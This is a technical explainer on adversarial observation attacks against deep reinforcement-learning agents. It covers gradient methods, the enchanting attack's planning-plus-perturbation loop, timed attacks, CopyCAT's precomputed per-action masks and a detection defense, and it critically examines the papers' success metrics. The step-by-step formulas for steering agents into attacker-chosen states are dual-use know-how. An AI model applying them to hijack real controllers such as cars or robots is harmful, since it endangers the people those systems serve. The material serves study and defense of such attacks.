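# Observation-perturbation attacks that steer deep reinforcement-learning agents toward attacker-chosen states

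## How false observations change what an agent does

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes in what the agent observes, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and outputs an action. Researchers have trained these agents to play video games, handle objects with robot arms and steer cars.

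An observation-perturbation attack changes a trained agent's behavior by falsifying its observations. The agent under attack is called the victim. Its policy stays fixed during the attack, and the attacker does not alter the network's weights, the reward or the environment. Many of these attacks only try to make the victim fail. In others, the attacker chooses a state or a way of behaving and shows the victim false observations until its own decisions lead to it. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early example, the enchanting attack, which steers game-playing agents to a chosen screen.

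### An agent that plays Pong

For an agent playing Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the *state* is the whole situation at one moment, made up of the positions of the ball and the two paddles and the ball's speed and direction. The *observation* is what the agent receives about that state. In the usual Atari set-up, this is the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A single image would not show which way the ball is moving. The *actions* are to move the paddle up, move it down or leave it where it is. After each action, the game moves to a new state and gives a reward of +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise.

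A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Strictly speaking, an agent that receives only a screen is in a *partially observable* MDP. Many authors write $s$ for both state and observation, which causes little trouble until an attacker makes the observation differ from the state.

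The agent's *policy* $\pi(a|x)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after observation $x$. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$, and it satisfies the Bellman equation,

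$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma V^\pi(s_1)\;\big|\;s_0=s\,\big],$$

which equates the value of a state with the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, $s_1$, averaged over the actions the policy may choose and the states they may lead to. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the Q-values of "up" and "down" lie far apart. When it is at the other end of the screen they are nearly equal.

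In an observation attack, as described in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024), the attacker replaces the true observation $x_t$ of the game's state $s_t$ with a false one, $x'_t$. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|x'_t)$, but the game moves on from the true state $s_t$. The false observation therefore affects the rest of the game only if it changes the victim's action.

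Observations are one of five targets of attack that Wu, Wang and colleagues list in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), along with the environment, rewards, actions and policies. Poisoned training corrupts the experience from which the agent learns. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, the attacker alters rewards so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger in the input. An action attack alters the agent's output before it reaches the environment. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), such attacks lead agents to an adversarial goal. A hostile opponent in the same game makes real moves that change the true state,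 and the victim observes them correctly.

### Computing a false input

The methods for finding an effective falsification come from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the way tiny changes add up across many inputs. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Raising each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The Pong agent's observation holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, so a change of 0.001 in each shifts such a sum by about $28m$, as much as turning 28 pixels of average weight from black to white.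 Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum mostly cancel.

A deep network is more than one weighted sum, but near any given input it behaves much like one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and his co-authors exploits this. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly the output of a network with weights $\theta$ fits the label $y$ on input $x$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full allowance in that direction:

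$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

At $\epsilon=0.25$ a network of a kind that normally errs on about 1 percent of handwritten digits misread 89.4 percent of them.

A single step trusts the linear approximation all the way out to $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{k},y))\big).$$

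The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back into the allowed region. If the limit applies to each pixel, the projection clips any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were close together, so the researchers conjectured, without proving it, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

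Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss as far as it allows. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces one particular label $t$:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

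Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before it converts scores into probabilities. The term $f$ is positive as long as some other label outscores $t$, so the search keeps trying to reduce it. The constant $\kappa$ can be set to require that $t$ win by a margin, and $c$ sets how heavily the search weighs reaching $t$ against keeping the perturbation small. A binary search finds a low value of $c$ at which the attack still succeeds.

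This precision takes more computation. Schott and colleagues estimate that FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, PGD needs tens to hundreds, and Carlini-Wagner needs thousands to tens of thousands of backward passes. The difference hardly matters for a photograph, but when the target is an agent that acts many times a second, the attacker has to finish each false frame before the agent's next decision.

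### From a wrong label to a chosen action

An agent that chooses among a few joystick moves has the same form as an image classifier, since it takes in an image and outputs one score per move. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply a correct action to serve as the label, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the agent's own choice. They assumed the policy was good, treated its highest-weighted action as the label $y$, and applied FGSM to raise the loss on it.

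Attacking a deep Q-network (DQN), a widely used kind of agent, required an extra step. A DQN outputs a Q-value for each action and always takes the action with the largest. A very small change to the input almost never changes which Q-value is largest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker can't use it to choose a perturbation. Huang and colleagues therefore used the softmax function to turn the Q-values into probabilities, but only when computing the attack. The agent still took the action with the largest Q-value.

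All this pushes the victim away from its preferred action without settling what it does instead. To impose a chosen action $a^\dagger$, the attacker puts $a^\dagger$ in the place of the label and *lowers* the loss:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,a^\dagger)\big).$$

The same substitution works for PGD, and in the Carlini-Wagner formula $a^\dagger$ replaces $t$. For a robot with continuous actions, such as motor torques, the attacker minimizes a distance between the robot's action and the target action. None of these methods is sure to succeed, because there may be no false image within the budget that produces $a^\dagger$ at that moment.

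### The first measurements

Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. For each pairing of game and algorithm they trained five policies from different random starts and kept up to three of the best. They then perturbed every frame and averaged the return over ten runs.

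In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. Neighboring gray levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart on the same scale, so storing the false frames in that format made them identical to the true ones. An attacker therefore cannot introduce these changes through an 8-bit camera and has to write them directly to the network's input.

The researchers also let the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. At $\epsilon=0.001$, that is enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. This version lowered returns the most, and in one Pong example the computed perturbation was a fake ball below the real one.

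Policies trained with DQN suffered more than the others in Pong and other games. Lin and colleagues also found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of their games, but not in Pong. There were at most three policies for each pairing of game and algorithm, and sometimes only one, so the ranking of algorithms is much less certain than the finding that all of them were vulnerable. Huang and colleagues presented their work as the first to attack a trained agent with adversarial examples, but Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier demonstration on DQN agents that same year.

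### What the attacker may change and what it knows

The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. It usually limits the change to each coordinate (the $L_\infty$ norm), but it can also limit the Euclidean length of the whole change ($L_2$) or the number of pixels altered ($L_0$). The budget determines the *perturbation set* $B(s)$, which contains all the false observations the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. The formal model of these attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), builds on this set. Budgets do not compare well across tasks, since a change of 0.001 means something different for pixel brightness than for a robot's joint velocity. Even for images, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance perfectly measures what a person would notice.

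An attacker may also want to falsify fewer frames to avoid detection. In a Pong game described by Lin and colleagues, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, made the agent lose the point, while one at step 25 had no effect on the reward. They attacked only when the policy weighted one action far above another, and did as much damage with about a quarter of the frames as they did by attacking every frame.

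A *white-box* attacker knows the victim's network and can compute gradients through it. A *black-box* attacker sees only the victim's inputs and actions, and a *no-box* attacker sees only its inputs. Attackers without the network usually compute perturbations on a substitute, because adversarial examples computed on one network often work on another that does the same task. Huang and colleagues tried this with a different policy trained by the same algorithm, and then with one trained by a different algorithm. The effect weakened at each step but remained considerable in most games, especially at larger perturbation budgets. They called this setting black-box, although their attacker could use the game simulator to train its own agents. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who records the victim's observations and Q-values, trains a surrogate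 to imitate them, and attacks the surrogate. This requires the victim's scores for every action, not just the action it takes. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that FGSM does well with white-box access but poorly without it, and that substitute models are often biased. Because "black-box" can refer to such different levels of access, a success rate reported under that label is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had.

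### Three things an attacker can want

A *reward-lowering attack* aims only to reduce the victim's return. A *state-targeted attack* aims to bring the victim to a chosen state. A *behavior-targeted attack* aims to make the victim act as a *target policy* picked by the attacker would. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes early attempts to impose a behavior, including one that makes a DQN follow an adversary's policy and one that makes an agent maximize the attacker's reward. Schott and colleagues cover both chosen states and chosen behaviors with one formula, in which the attacker maximizes a reward it has defined, such as one given when a car crashes.

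Many different mistakes can lower an agent's return. In Pong, the attacker can cause any missed ball and need not know what happens after the wrong move. Reaching a chosen state is harder because it usually takes a particular sequence of actions. If each false frame produces the wanted action 95 percent of the time, the plan needs 40 such actions in a row, and failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 13 percent of the time ($0.95^{40}$). The attacker can make a new plan after a failure, but it then has to predict how the game will respond to each action, and knowing the victim's network is not enough to do that.

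The attacker cannot prepare all its false frames in advance, because the frame it must falsify at each step depends on the victim's earlier actions and on chance. The rules of the game also limit where the attacker can steer the victim, since no false image can make the paddle jump across the screen. A behavior-targeted attacker must induce the action it wants in every state that comes up, though it doesn't have to bring the victim to a particular state. If it fails once, the victim can end up in states where the attacker's perturbations work less well.

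The success of a steering attack also has to be measured by whether the agent reaches the state the attacker chose. An agent's score can collapse without the agent getting near that state, and an agent can reach it without losing any reward. The halved returns that Huang and colleagues reported therefore don't show whether those agents could have been steered to a particular state.

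## The enchanting attack on Atari agents

Lin and colleagues designed the enchanting attack to steer a game-playing agent from its current screen to a chosen one in a fixed number of steps, $H$. The attacker first plans the moves it would make to reach the target if it controlled the game directly. It then falsifies the victim's next observation so that the victim makes the first of those moves. The planning uses no information about the victim, so the same planner would work against any agent that plays the same game. Falsifying the observation requires access to the victim's network, so the attack is white-box.

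### Forecasting the screen

To plan, the attacker has to know what each sequence of moves would do to the game. Lin and colleagues treated the screen image as the state and trained a neural network $M$ to predict it:

$$\hat{x}_{t+H} = M(x_t,\; a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}).$$

They took the design from Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*. One version of that network compresses the last four frames into 2,048 numbers, $h_1, h_2, \dots$, that describe the scene. It then transforms this description according to the chosen action and turns the result back into an image. In its simplest form the middle stage is

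$$h'_i=\sum_{j,l} W_{ijl}\,h_j\,a_l+b_i,$$

where $a_l$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all the others. Each action therefore has its own table of weights, and "up" and "down" change the same scene in different ways. (The actual network uses a more compact approximation of this formula.) To look further ahead, the network takes its own predicted frame as input and predicts the next one.

For each game, Oh and colleagues trained the network on about 500,000 frames from a DQN agent that they forced to move at random 30 percent of the time. An attacker needs random moves in the data because its plans may include moves that a good player avoids. The predictions stayed reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game.

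Errors grow, however, when a network uses its own output as input. In one maze example, a version of the network placed the player's character a pixel or two from its true position. The real character had reached a crossroads and turned upward, but the predicted one was still in the corridor and kept going right. Within a few steps, the predicted screen was entirely different from the real one.

### Searching for a sequence of moves

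With three moves available in Pong, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 moves ($3^{20}$), far too many to try. Lin and colleagues searched them with the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences at random and gradually concentrates on the kinds that do well. The attacker keeps a probability for each move at each step of the plan. It draws 2,000 sequences from these probabilities, predicts the final screen for each, and ranks the sequences by the Euclidean distance between that screen and the target screen $x_g$:

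$$D(x_g,\hat{x}_{t+H})=\|x_g-\hat{x}_{t+H}\|_2 .$$

It keeps the best 400 and resets the probabilities to match them. If $a_i^{(k)}$ is the $i$-th move of the $k$-th surviving sequence, the new probability of move $a$ at step $i$ is the share of survivors that make it there:

$$q_i(a)=\frac{1}{400}\sum_{k=1}^{400}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{(k)}=a\big].$$

Suppose the target screen shows the Pong paddle higher than it is now. Sequences with many "up" moves end closer to the target, so more than a third of the moves in the surviving sequences are "up", and the next 2,000 sequences contain more "up" moves. After five rounds, the attacker chooses the sampled sequence whose predicted screen is closest to the target.

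The method can fail where moves work only in combination. In Ms. Pacman, half of the best sequences might go around a wall on the left and half on the right. The method resets the probabilities separately for each step, which discards the information about which moves belonged together, so many of the new sequences would start left, turn right and run into the wall.

### One false frame, then a new plan

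The attacker now has a plan but imposes only the first move on the victim. It runs the Carlini-Wagner method with that move as the target label, and stops once no pixel differs from its true value by more than 0.007. That limit is a little under two gray levels of an 8-bit image, so the perturbation can survive rounding to 8 bits, unlike the 0.001 changes that Huang and colleagues tested. The victim acts on the altered frame, and the game produces a new screen. The attacker then discards the rest of its plan and searches again from the new screen.

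Lin and colleagues replan because the last perturbation may have failed. If the victim moved down instead of up as planned, the remaining moves start from the wrong place. Replanning also corrects errors in the forecast. Finn and Levine (2016) gave this second reason in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, where they used the same procedure to make robot arms push objects across a table. Their robot predicted video, searched for actions with the cross-entropy method, carried out one action, looked again and replanned. The robot could execute its planned action directly, whereas an enchanting attacker depends on the victim's network to produce the action.

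Replanning can't always make up for a wasted move. The target is a screen at a particular time, with the ball in a particular place, and each wasted move leaves one fewer step to reach it. A later plan also can't restore a life that the victim loses on the way.

The attack also requires a lot of computation. Five rounds of 2,000 sequences, each 20 steps long, require 200,000 predicted frames before the victim's first move, and the attacker must also run the Carlini-Wagner optimization. An Atari emulator can wait between steps while this happens, but an agent that acts 15 times a second, the rate in the data of Oh and colleagues, leaves only 67 milliseconds. The CopyCAT paper, which presents a later attack that uses perturbations computed in advance, criticizes the enchanting attack for its slowness and for the access it requires.

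### The experiment and its headline figure

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on A3C and DQN agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They let the agent play normally up to one of ten starting points, spaced from the beginning of the game to 90 percent of its average length, and saved the game there. To create a target, they played $H$ random moves and recorded the resulting screen. They then restored the saved game, ran the attack for $H$ steps and compared the final screen with the recorded one. They used $H$ values of 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120.

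The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in Ms. Pacman, Pong and Qbert for horizons below 40 steps. The paper's abstract gives the 70 percent figure but omits the horizon limit and the two other games, in which the attack did worse. The only horizons tested below 40 steps were 1, 5, 10 and 20. The longest of these lasts 1.3 seconds at 15 decisions a second, so the result covers short stretches of play.

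Lin and colleagues describe ten starting points but do not say how many attacks they ran from each, so the number of trials is also uncertain. If they ran one from each, "more than 70 percent" means at least eight successes out of ten, and the 95 percent confidence interval for eight out of ten is about 44 to 97 percent.

### How close is close enough?

An attack counted as a success if the distance between the final screen and the target screen, divided by a constant "given by the image resolution", was no more than 1. Lin and colleagues don't specify the exact constant or the scale of the pixel values. For images of 84 by 84 pixels, the test could be far stricter or looser depending on these two details.

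| Pixel values | Distance divided by | Largest difference that still counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 84 or 7,056 | any difference at all |
| 0 to 255 | 84 (the side of the image) | one pixel off by 84 gray levels |
| 0 to 255 | 7,056 (the number of pixels) | about 765 pixels, or 11 percent of the screen, switched from black to white |

The victims' networks received pixel values from 0 to 1, but the test can't have used that scale. Two 84-by-84 images can be at most 84 apart on it, so every attack would have succeeded, yet the success rates were lower in Seaquest and Chopper Command. The test in the middle row is very demanding, since a ball one pixel out of place could count as a failure. The test in the last row is very lenient. In Pong the ball and both paddles together cover far less than 11 percent of the screen, so the attack would pass even if all of them were in the wrong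 place. A 70 percent success rate would therefore be impressive on the middle row's test but close to meaningless on the last row's.

Whole-screen distance is a poor measure of where an agent has gone, because the attacker influences only what the victim controls, typically one small figure, and the rest of the image is often the same whatever the victim does. Oh and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their frame-prediction network with one that ignored the agent's actions. The network that ignored actions failed to predict the controlled object at all, yet its squared error was not much larger, except in Seaquest. The difference became much clearer when a DQN agent played from the predicted frames, because playing depends on where the controlled object is.

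Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, found similar mismatches in simulated robots that plan with predicted video. In a slide-opening task, they changed how one prediction model was trained, and its score on a standard measure of video realism improved from 22.5 to 4.9 (lower is better), but the planner's success rate with that model fell from 58 to 10 percent. They therefore judged success from the simulator's record of the objects rather than from the image. The same could be done for Atari, where the emulator's memory holds the positions of the paddle and the ball.

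### Targets nobody chose, and a missing comparison

Lin and colleagues chose their targets at random to avoid the bias of picking them by hand. This also guaranteed that every target was reachable, since a sequence of exactly $H$ moves had just led to it. Tian and colleagues also made sure that their robots' goals were reachable, because a goal image may show something that the robot cannot bring about. This is a sensible way to test a planner. But Lin and colleagues motivate the attack with the example of making a car hit a certain obstacle, and an attacker with that goal has no guarantee that it is reachable. In their conclusion, they refer to "maliciously defined target states", but none of the targets in the experiment was chosen to harm the victim.

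Random moves also tend to end near where they started. Suppose each Pong move shifts the paddle up by one unit, down by one unit or not at all, with equal probability. After 20 random moves the paddle is typically about 3.7 units from its starting point ($\sqrt{20\cdot 2/3}$), although 20 moves in one direction would carry it 20 units if no wall stopped it. Reaching a target generated this way therefore takes much less steering than the number of steps suggests.

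Lin and colleagues report success rates only for attacked A3C and DQN agents. They don't report how often the same agents, starting from the same saved games, would come within the tolerance without an attack, and they give no rates for random perturbations or random moves. At a horizon of one step, the unattacked agent will sometimes make the same move that produced the target. At 20 steps, it could pass a lenient tolerance just by staying in the same part of the screen. The attack's contribution is the difference between the attacked and unattacked success rates, which can't be calculated without the unattacked rate.

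*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial model of a better test. It compared an attack found by reinforcement learning with random search for the same target state, which was a failure such as a one-legged simulated robot turning over or a car driving off the road. Random search ended further from the target. The attacker altered the physics of the environment, not the observations, so the result does not supply the missing comparison for the enchanting attack, but it shows that such a comparison was practical.

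Even so, the attack probably had some effect, since targeted perturbations change the actions of undefended agents and planning with a video model works well enough to move real objects. The experiment is good evidence that the two can be combined over short horizons, but it doesn't support 70 percent as an estimate of how often an attacker could bring an agent to a state of the attacker's choosing.

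### Why Seaquest and Chopper Command were harder

Both games contain several enemies that appear at random, and Lin and colleagues say these made their video model less accurate. Oh and colleagues had already seen the problem in Seaquest, where new objects enter from the left or right at random. Their network drew new objects with plausible shapes and movements, but often not the ones that actually appeared. It also had trouble with small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, because missing a few pixels adds very little to the training error. A bullet can end the agent's life before it reaches the target state.

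The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Lin and colleagues report whether the victim reached the target state, not how often each false frame produced the planned move, so the perturbations may have failed more often in these two games. The success measure may also have contributed, since an enemy in a different place makes the final screen differ from the target even when the victim's submarine is where the attacker wanted it. Replacing the video model with the emulator, which makes no prediction errors, would have shown whether forecasting errors were the main problem.

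### Choosing when to attack

The other attack in the paper, the strategically timed attack, has no destination. It aims only to lower the victim's return, and on average it did as much damage with 25 percent of the frames as with all of them. For a game of $L$ steps there are $2^L$ ways to choose which frames to falsify, so Lin and colleagues used a shortcut. They measured how strongly the policy prefers its favorite action to its least favorite one,

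$$c(x_t)=\max_a \pi(a|x_t)-\min_a \pi(a|x_t),$$

and attacked only when $c(x_t)$ reached a threshold $\beta$, pushing the victim toward its least-preferred action. For DQN agents they converted the Q-values into probabilities first, as Huang and colleagues had done.

Lin and colleagues found the 25 percent figure by trying a range of values for the threshold $\beta$ and taking the lowest attack rate that did equal damage. An attacker who had to fix $\beta$ in advance might need to attack more frames.

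This attack needs no forecast, because the attacker can tell from the victim's own policy which moments matter. That information is of little use for luring, because a move that makes no difference to the score may still take the victim toward the target, and the attacker has to impose it even when $c$ is close to zero. Such moves should be easier to impose, since a victim with no strong preference can be swayed by a smaller perturbation. The harder moves are those that conflict with something the victim strongly prefers, such as going after the ball.

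Under the timed attack, Lin and colleagues' DQN agents were more vulnerable than their A3C agents, except in Pong. Since A3C generally plays Atari better than DQN, they took this as a sign that a stronger agent may be more robust, and pointed to a similar finding for image classifiers. The Pong exception is awkward because Pong is their own example of a game that such agents play better than people. Two algorithms are also too few to separate the effect of playing strength from that of their other differences. For example, A3C learns action probabilities while DQN learns Q-values, which could by itself change how easily a perturbation flips an action. A better test would compare weaker and stronger agents trained by the same algorithm.

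### Planning after the enchanting attack

Later attacks also use a learned model of the environment's dynamics, but in a different way. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* applies this kind of model to simulated bodies, such as a walker and a humanoid, whose actions are continuous quantities rather than a handful of joystick moves. The paper reports that this is much more effective and efficient than attacks that use no model of the environment.

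*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) presents an attack that steers a simulated driving agent to a chosen state with a single pattern fixed to the ground. The attacker learns a differentiable model of the environment and uses its gradients to work out how changing the pattern would alter what the car sees, how it steers and where it ends up. All the planning happens before the drive, so the attacker no longer has to compute a new image at every step, but the pattern has to work from every position the car passes through. Because the pattern is an object in the scene, the attack goes slightly beyond falsifying observations.

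At the other extreme, the attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) predicts only one step ahead. It learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, and it starts a new search at every control step. Predicting one step ahead avoids the errors that grow over a long forecast, but the attacker cannot plan a detour.

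The same kind of forecast can also help the victim. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the enchanting attack paper, tests a defense on DQN agents in five Atari games. The defender predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then runs the policy on both the predicted and the observed frame. If the two sets of action probabilities differ too much, the defender raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame. The agents kept much of their reward even when the attacker falsified a large share of the frames.

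The attacks in that test did not steer toward a target, and the attacker did not know about the defense. Lin, Liu and colleagues left open what would happen if the attacker did know. They considered that it might use its own frame predictor to fool the defender's, and an enchanting attacker already has such a predictor. In Pong, the detector worked better when its forecasts were more accurate. Games with many random enemies, which were hard to attack because their frames are hard to predict, could therefore be hard to defend for the same reason.

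Some recent agents do the forecasting themselves. They choose actions by planning inside a *world model*, a learned simulation of their environment. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, attack such agents through the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, the part of the model that compresses an image into an internal description. The attacker picks an image $x_{tgt}$ of some other state and looks for a small change to the real image that gives it the same description:

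$$\min_{x_{adv}}\ \mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{E}(x_{tgt}),\,\mathcal{E}(x_{adv})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_{adv}-x_{real}\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between descriptions. The victim then plans as though it were in the other state. This attacker chooses a state in which the moves it wants would be optimal and leaves the planning to the victim, whereas an enchanting attacker works out the moves itself and imposes them one at a time. Rathbun and colleagues note that such a state doesn't always exist, because some behavior would not be optimal in any state.

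## Fixed perturbations that take over a policy, from Atari to robots

The enchanting attack searches for a plan and computes a new perturbation before every move it imposes. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) does nearly all of that work before the attack begins. The attacker prepares one perturbation, called a mask, for each action the victim can take. Adding the "left" mask to any screen should make the victim go left. With a full set of masks, the attacker can impose the choices of any target policy, which makes CopyCAT a behavior-targeted attack.

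### Two objections to earlier attacks

Hussenot and colleagues first object that Lin and colleagues' attack is too slow for a system acting in real time, because it runs a new optimization for every frame. They make the same complaint about FGSM, although they later accept it as fast enough for a real-time baseline.

The other objection is that perturbing a DQN agent's whole four-frame input requires write access to the agent's memory, because the agent has already stored three of those frames. A CopyCAT attacker changes only the newest frame, before it reaches the agent. The attacker knows the victim's network but alters nothing inside the agent, which Hussenot and colleagues call the read-only setting.

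This leaves the attacker with 7,056 numbers to change instead of 28,224. Each falsified frame also stays in the agent's memory for three more decisions. After a few steps, the agent is acting on four falsified frames at once, and their masks may be designed to cause different actions.

### One mask for each action

To fit the masks, the attacker records 10,000 frames while the victim plays undisturbed. For each action $a$ it then looks for the mask $\delta_a$ that makes the victim most likely to choose $a$, on average over the recorded frames:

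$$\max_{\delta_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_t\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\pi\big(a\,\big|\,f(o_t+\delta_a,\;o_{1:t-1})\big)-\alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded frames, $o_t$ is the newest frame, and $f$ combines it with the earlier frames into the victim's input. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty on the size of the whole mask. The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which must be a mistake, because in a maximization it would reward large masks. The text describes $\alpha$ as a way to keep masks small, and in the experiments, masks worked better as $\alpha$ fell.

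A linear model shows why one mask might work on every screen. If the score of action $a$ were $w_a\cdot x$ for a screen $x$, adding a mask $\delta$ would change the score by $w_a\cdot\delta$, whatever the screen. A mask that raised $a$'s score relative to every other action's by more than the largest gap on any screen would make the network choose $a$ on all of them. Deep networks are not linear, so the attacker has to fit the mask to many screens and hope that it also works on others. The mask has to work on new screens because a victim that follows a different policy will reach screens it never reached while playing undisturbed. Hussenot and colleagues hypothesize that a mask moves the whole range of possible screens into a region where the network chooses the wanted action, but they don't test this directly.

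During the attack, the target policy selects an action based on the true state of the game. The attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame, the victim acts on the result, and the cycle repeats. The attacker computes no gradients at this stage. It also makes no forecasts, because the target policy can respond to whatever happens next.

### A rising score as evidence of control

To test whether their attack controlled the victim or merely disrupted it, Hussenot and colleagues trained the victims with DQN and the target policy with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They chose three Atari games in which Rainbow scores clearly higher: Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. An attack that merely confused the victim would lower its score, so if the score rises to Rainbow's level, the victim is very probably playing as Rainbow would. For each setting of $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$, they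 attacked five separately trained victims for 80 games each. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action in place of the new one, so the attacker couldn't rely on a memorized sequence.

Once $\epsilon$ was at least 0.04 and $\alpha$ was below $10^{-6}$, CopyCAT consistently made the victims choose the target's action more than 99 percent of the time, and their average score reached that of the Rainbow agent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.04 is about ten gray levels of an 8-bit image. This limit is nearly six times the one Lin and colleagues used, so a mask that must work on every screen seems to need a higher limit than one made for a single screen. But most of the mask's pixels can stay well below the limit. One Space Invaders mask with $\epsilon=0.03$ had a Euclidean length of 0.78, against 2.52 for an FGSM perturbation with the same limit.

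For comparison, the researchers also attacked the newest frame with targeted FGSM, computing a new perturbation at each step toward the action that the same Rainbow policy chose. The victim's actions matched Rainbow's at most about 75 percent of the time, in Space Invaders, and its score didn't reach Rainbow's in any of the three games. FGSM did worse than CopyCAT's fixed masks even though it tailored each perturbation to a single screen. This is because FGSM takes only one gradient step, while CopyCAT optimizes each mask at length before the game begins. The result doesn't show that fixed masks would beat PGD or Carlini-Wagner perturbations made for each frame, which Hussenot and colleagues left out as too slow.

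The score is also an indirect measure, since two policies can earn the same number of points in different ways. Here the match in actions supports it, and a victim would be unlikely to play better under attack for any other reason. A more serious limitation is that the DQN and Rainbow agents both learned to shoot the invaders, so the victim might have made many of the attacker's chosen moves anyway.

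Hussenot and colleagues tried to answer this by attacking a DQN with random weights, whose behavior is unrelated to Rainbow's. CopyCAT could make it follow Rainbow, but FGSM did at least as well, because an untrained network is easier to fool. The experiment shows that the victim's policy need not resemble the target policy. Neither experiment tests the harder case, in which a well-trained victim is forced to act against what it learned, for example by steering into enemy fire.

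### Why matching most of the actions can fail

CopyCAT induced the target's action 85 percent of the time in one setting, but the victim's score never reached the target's. At that rate, the victim makes a wrong move about once every seven decisions, or roughly twice a second at 15 decisions a second. At 99 percent, it makes one about every seven seconds, so the target policy has much longer to recover from each.

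The rate also counts moves that required no attack. Hussenot and colleagues report how often the two policies agree without interference, and attacks should be judged against this baseline. If the policies agreed on 60 percent of moves, a rate of 85 percent would mean that, out of every 100 moves, the attacker changed only 25 of the 40 it needed to change.

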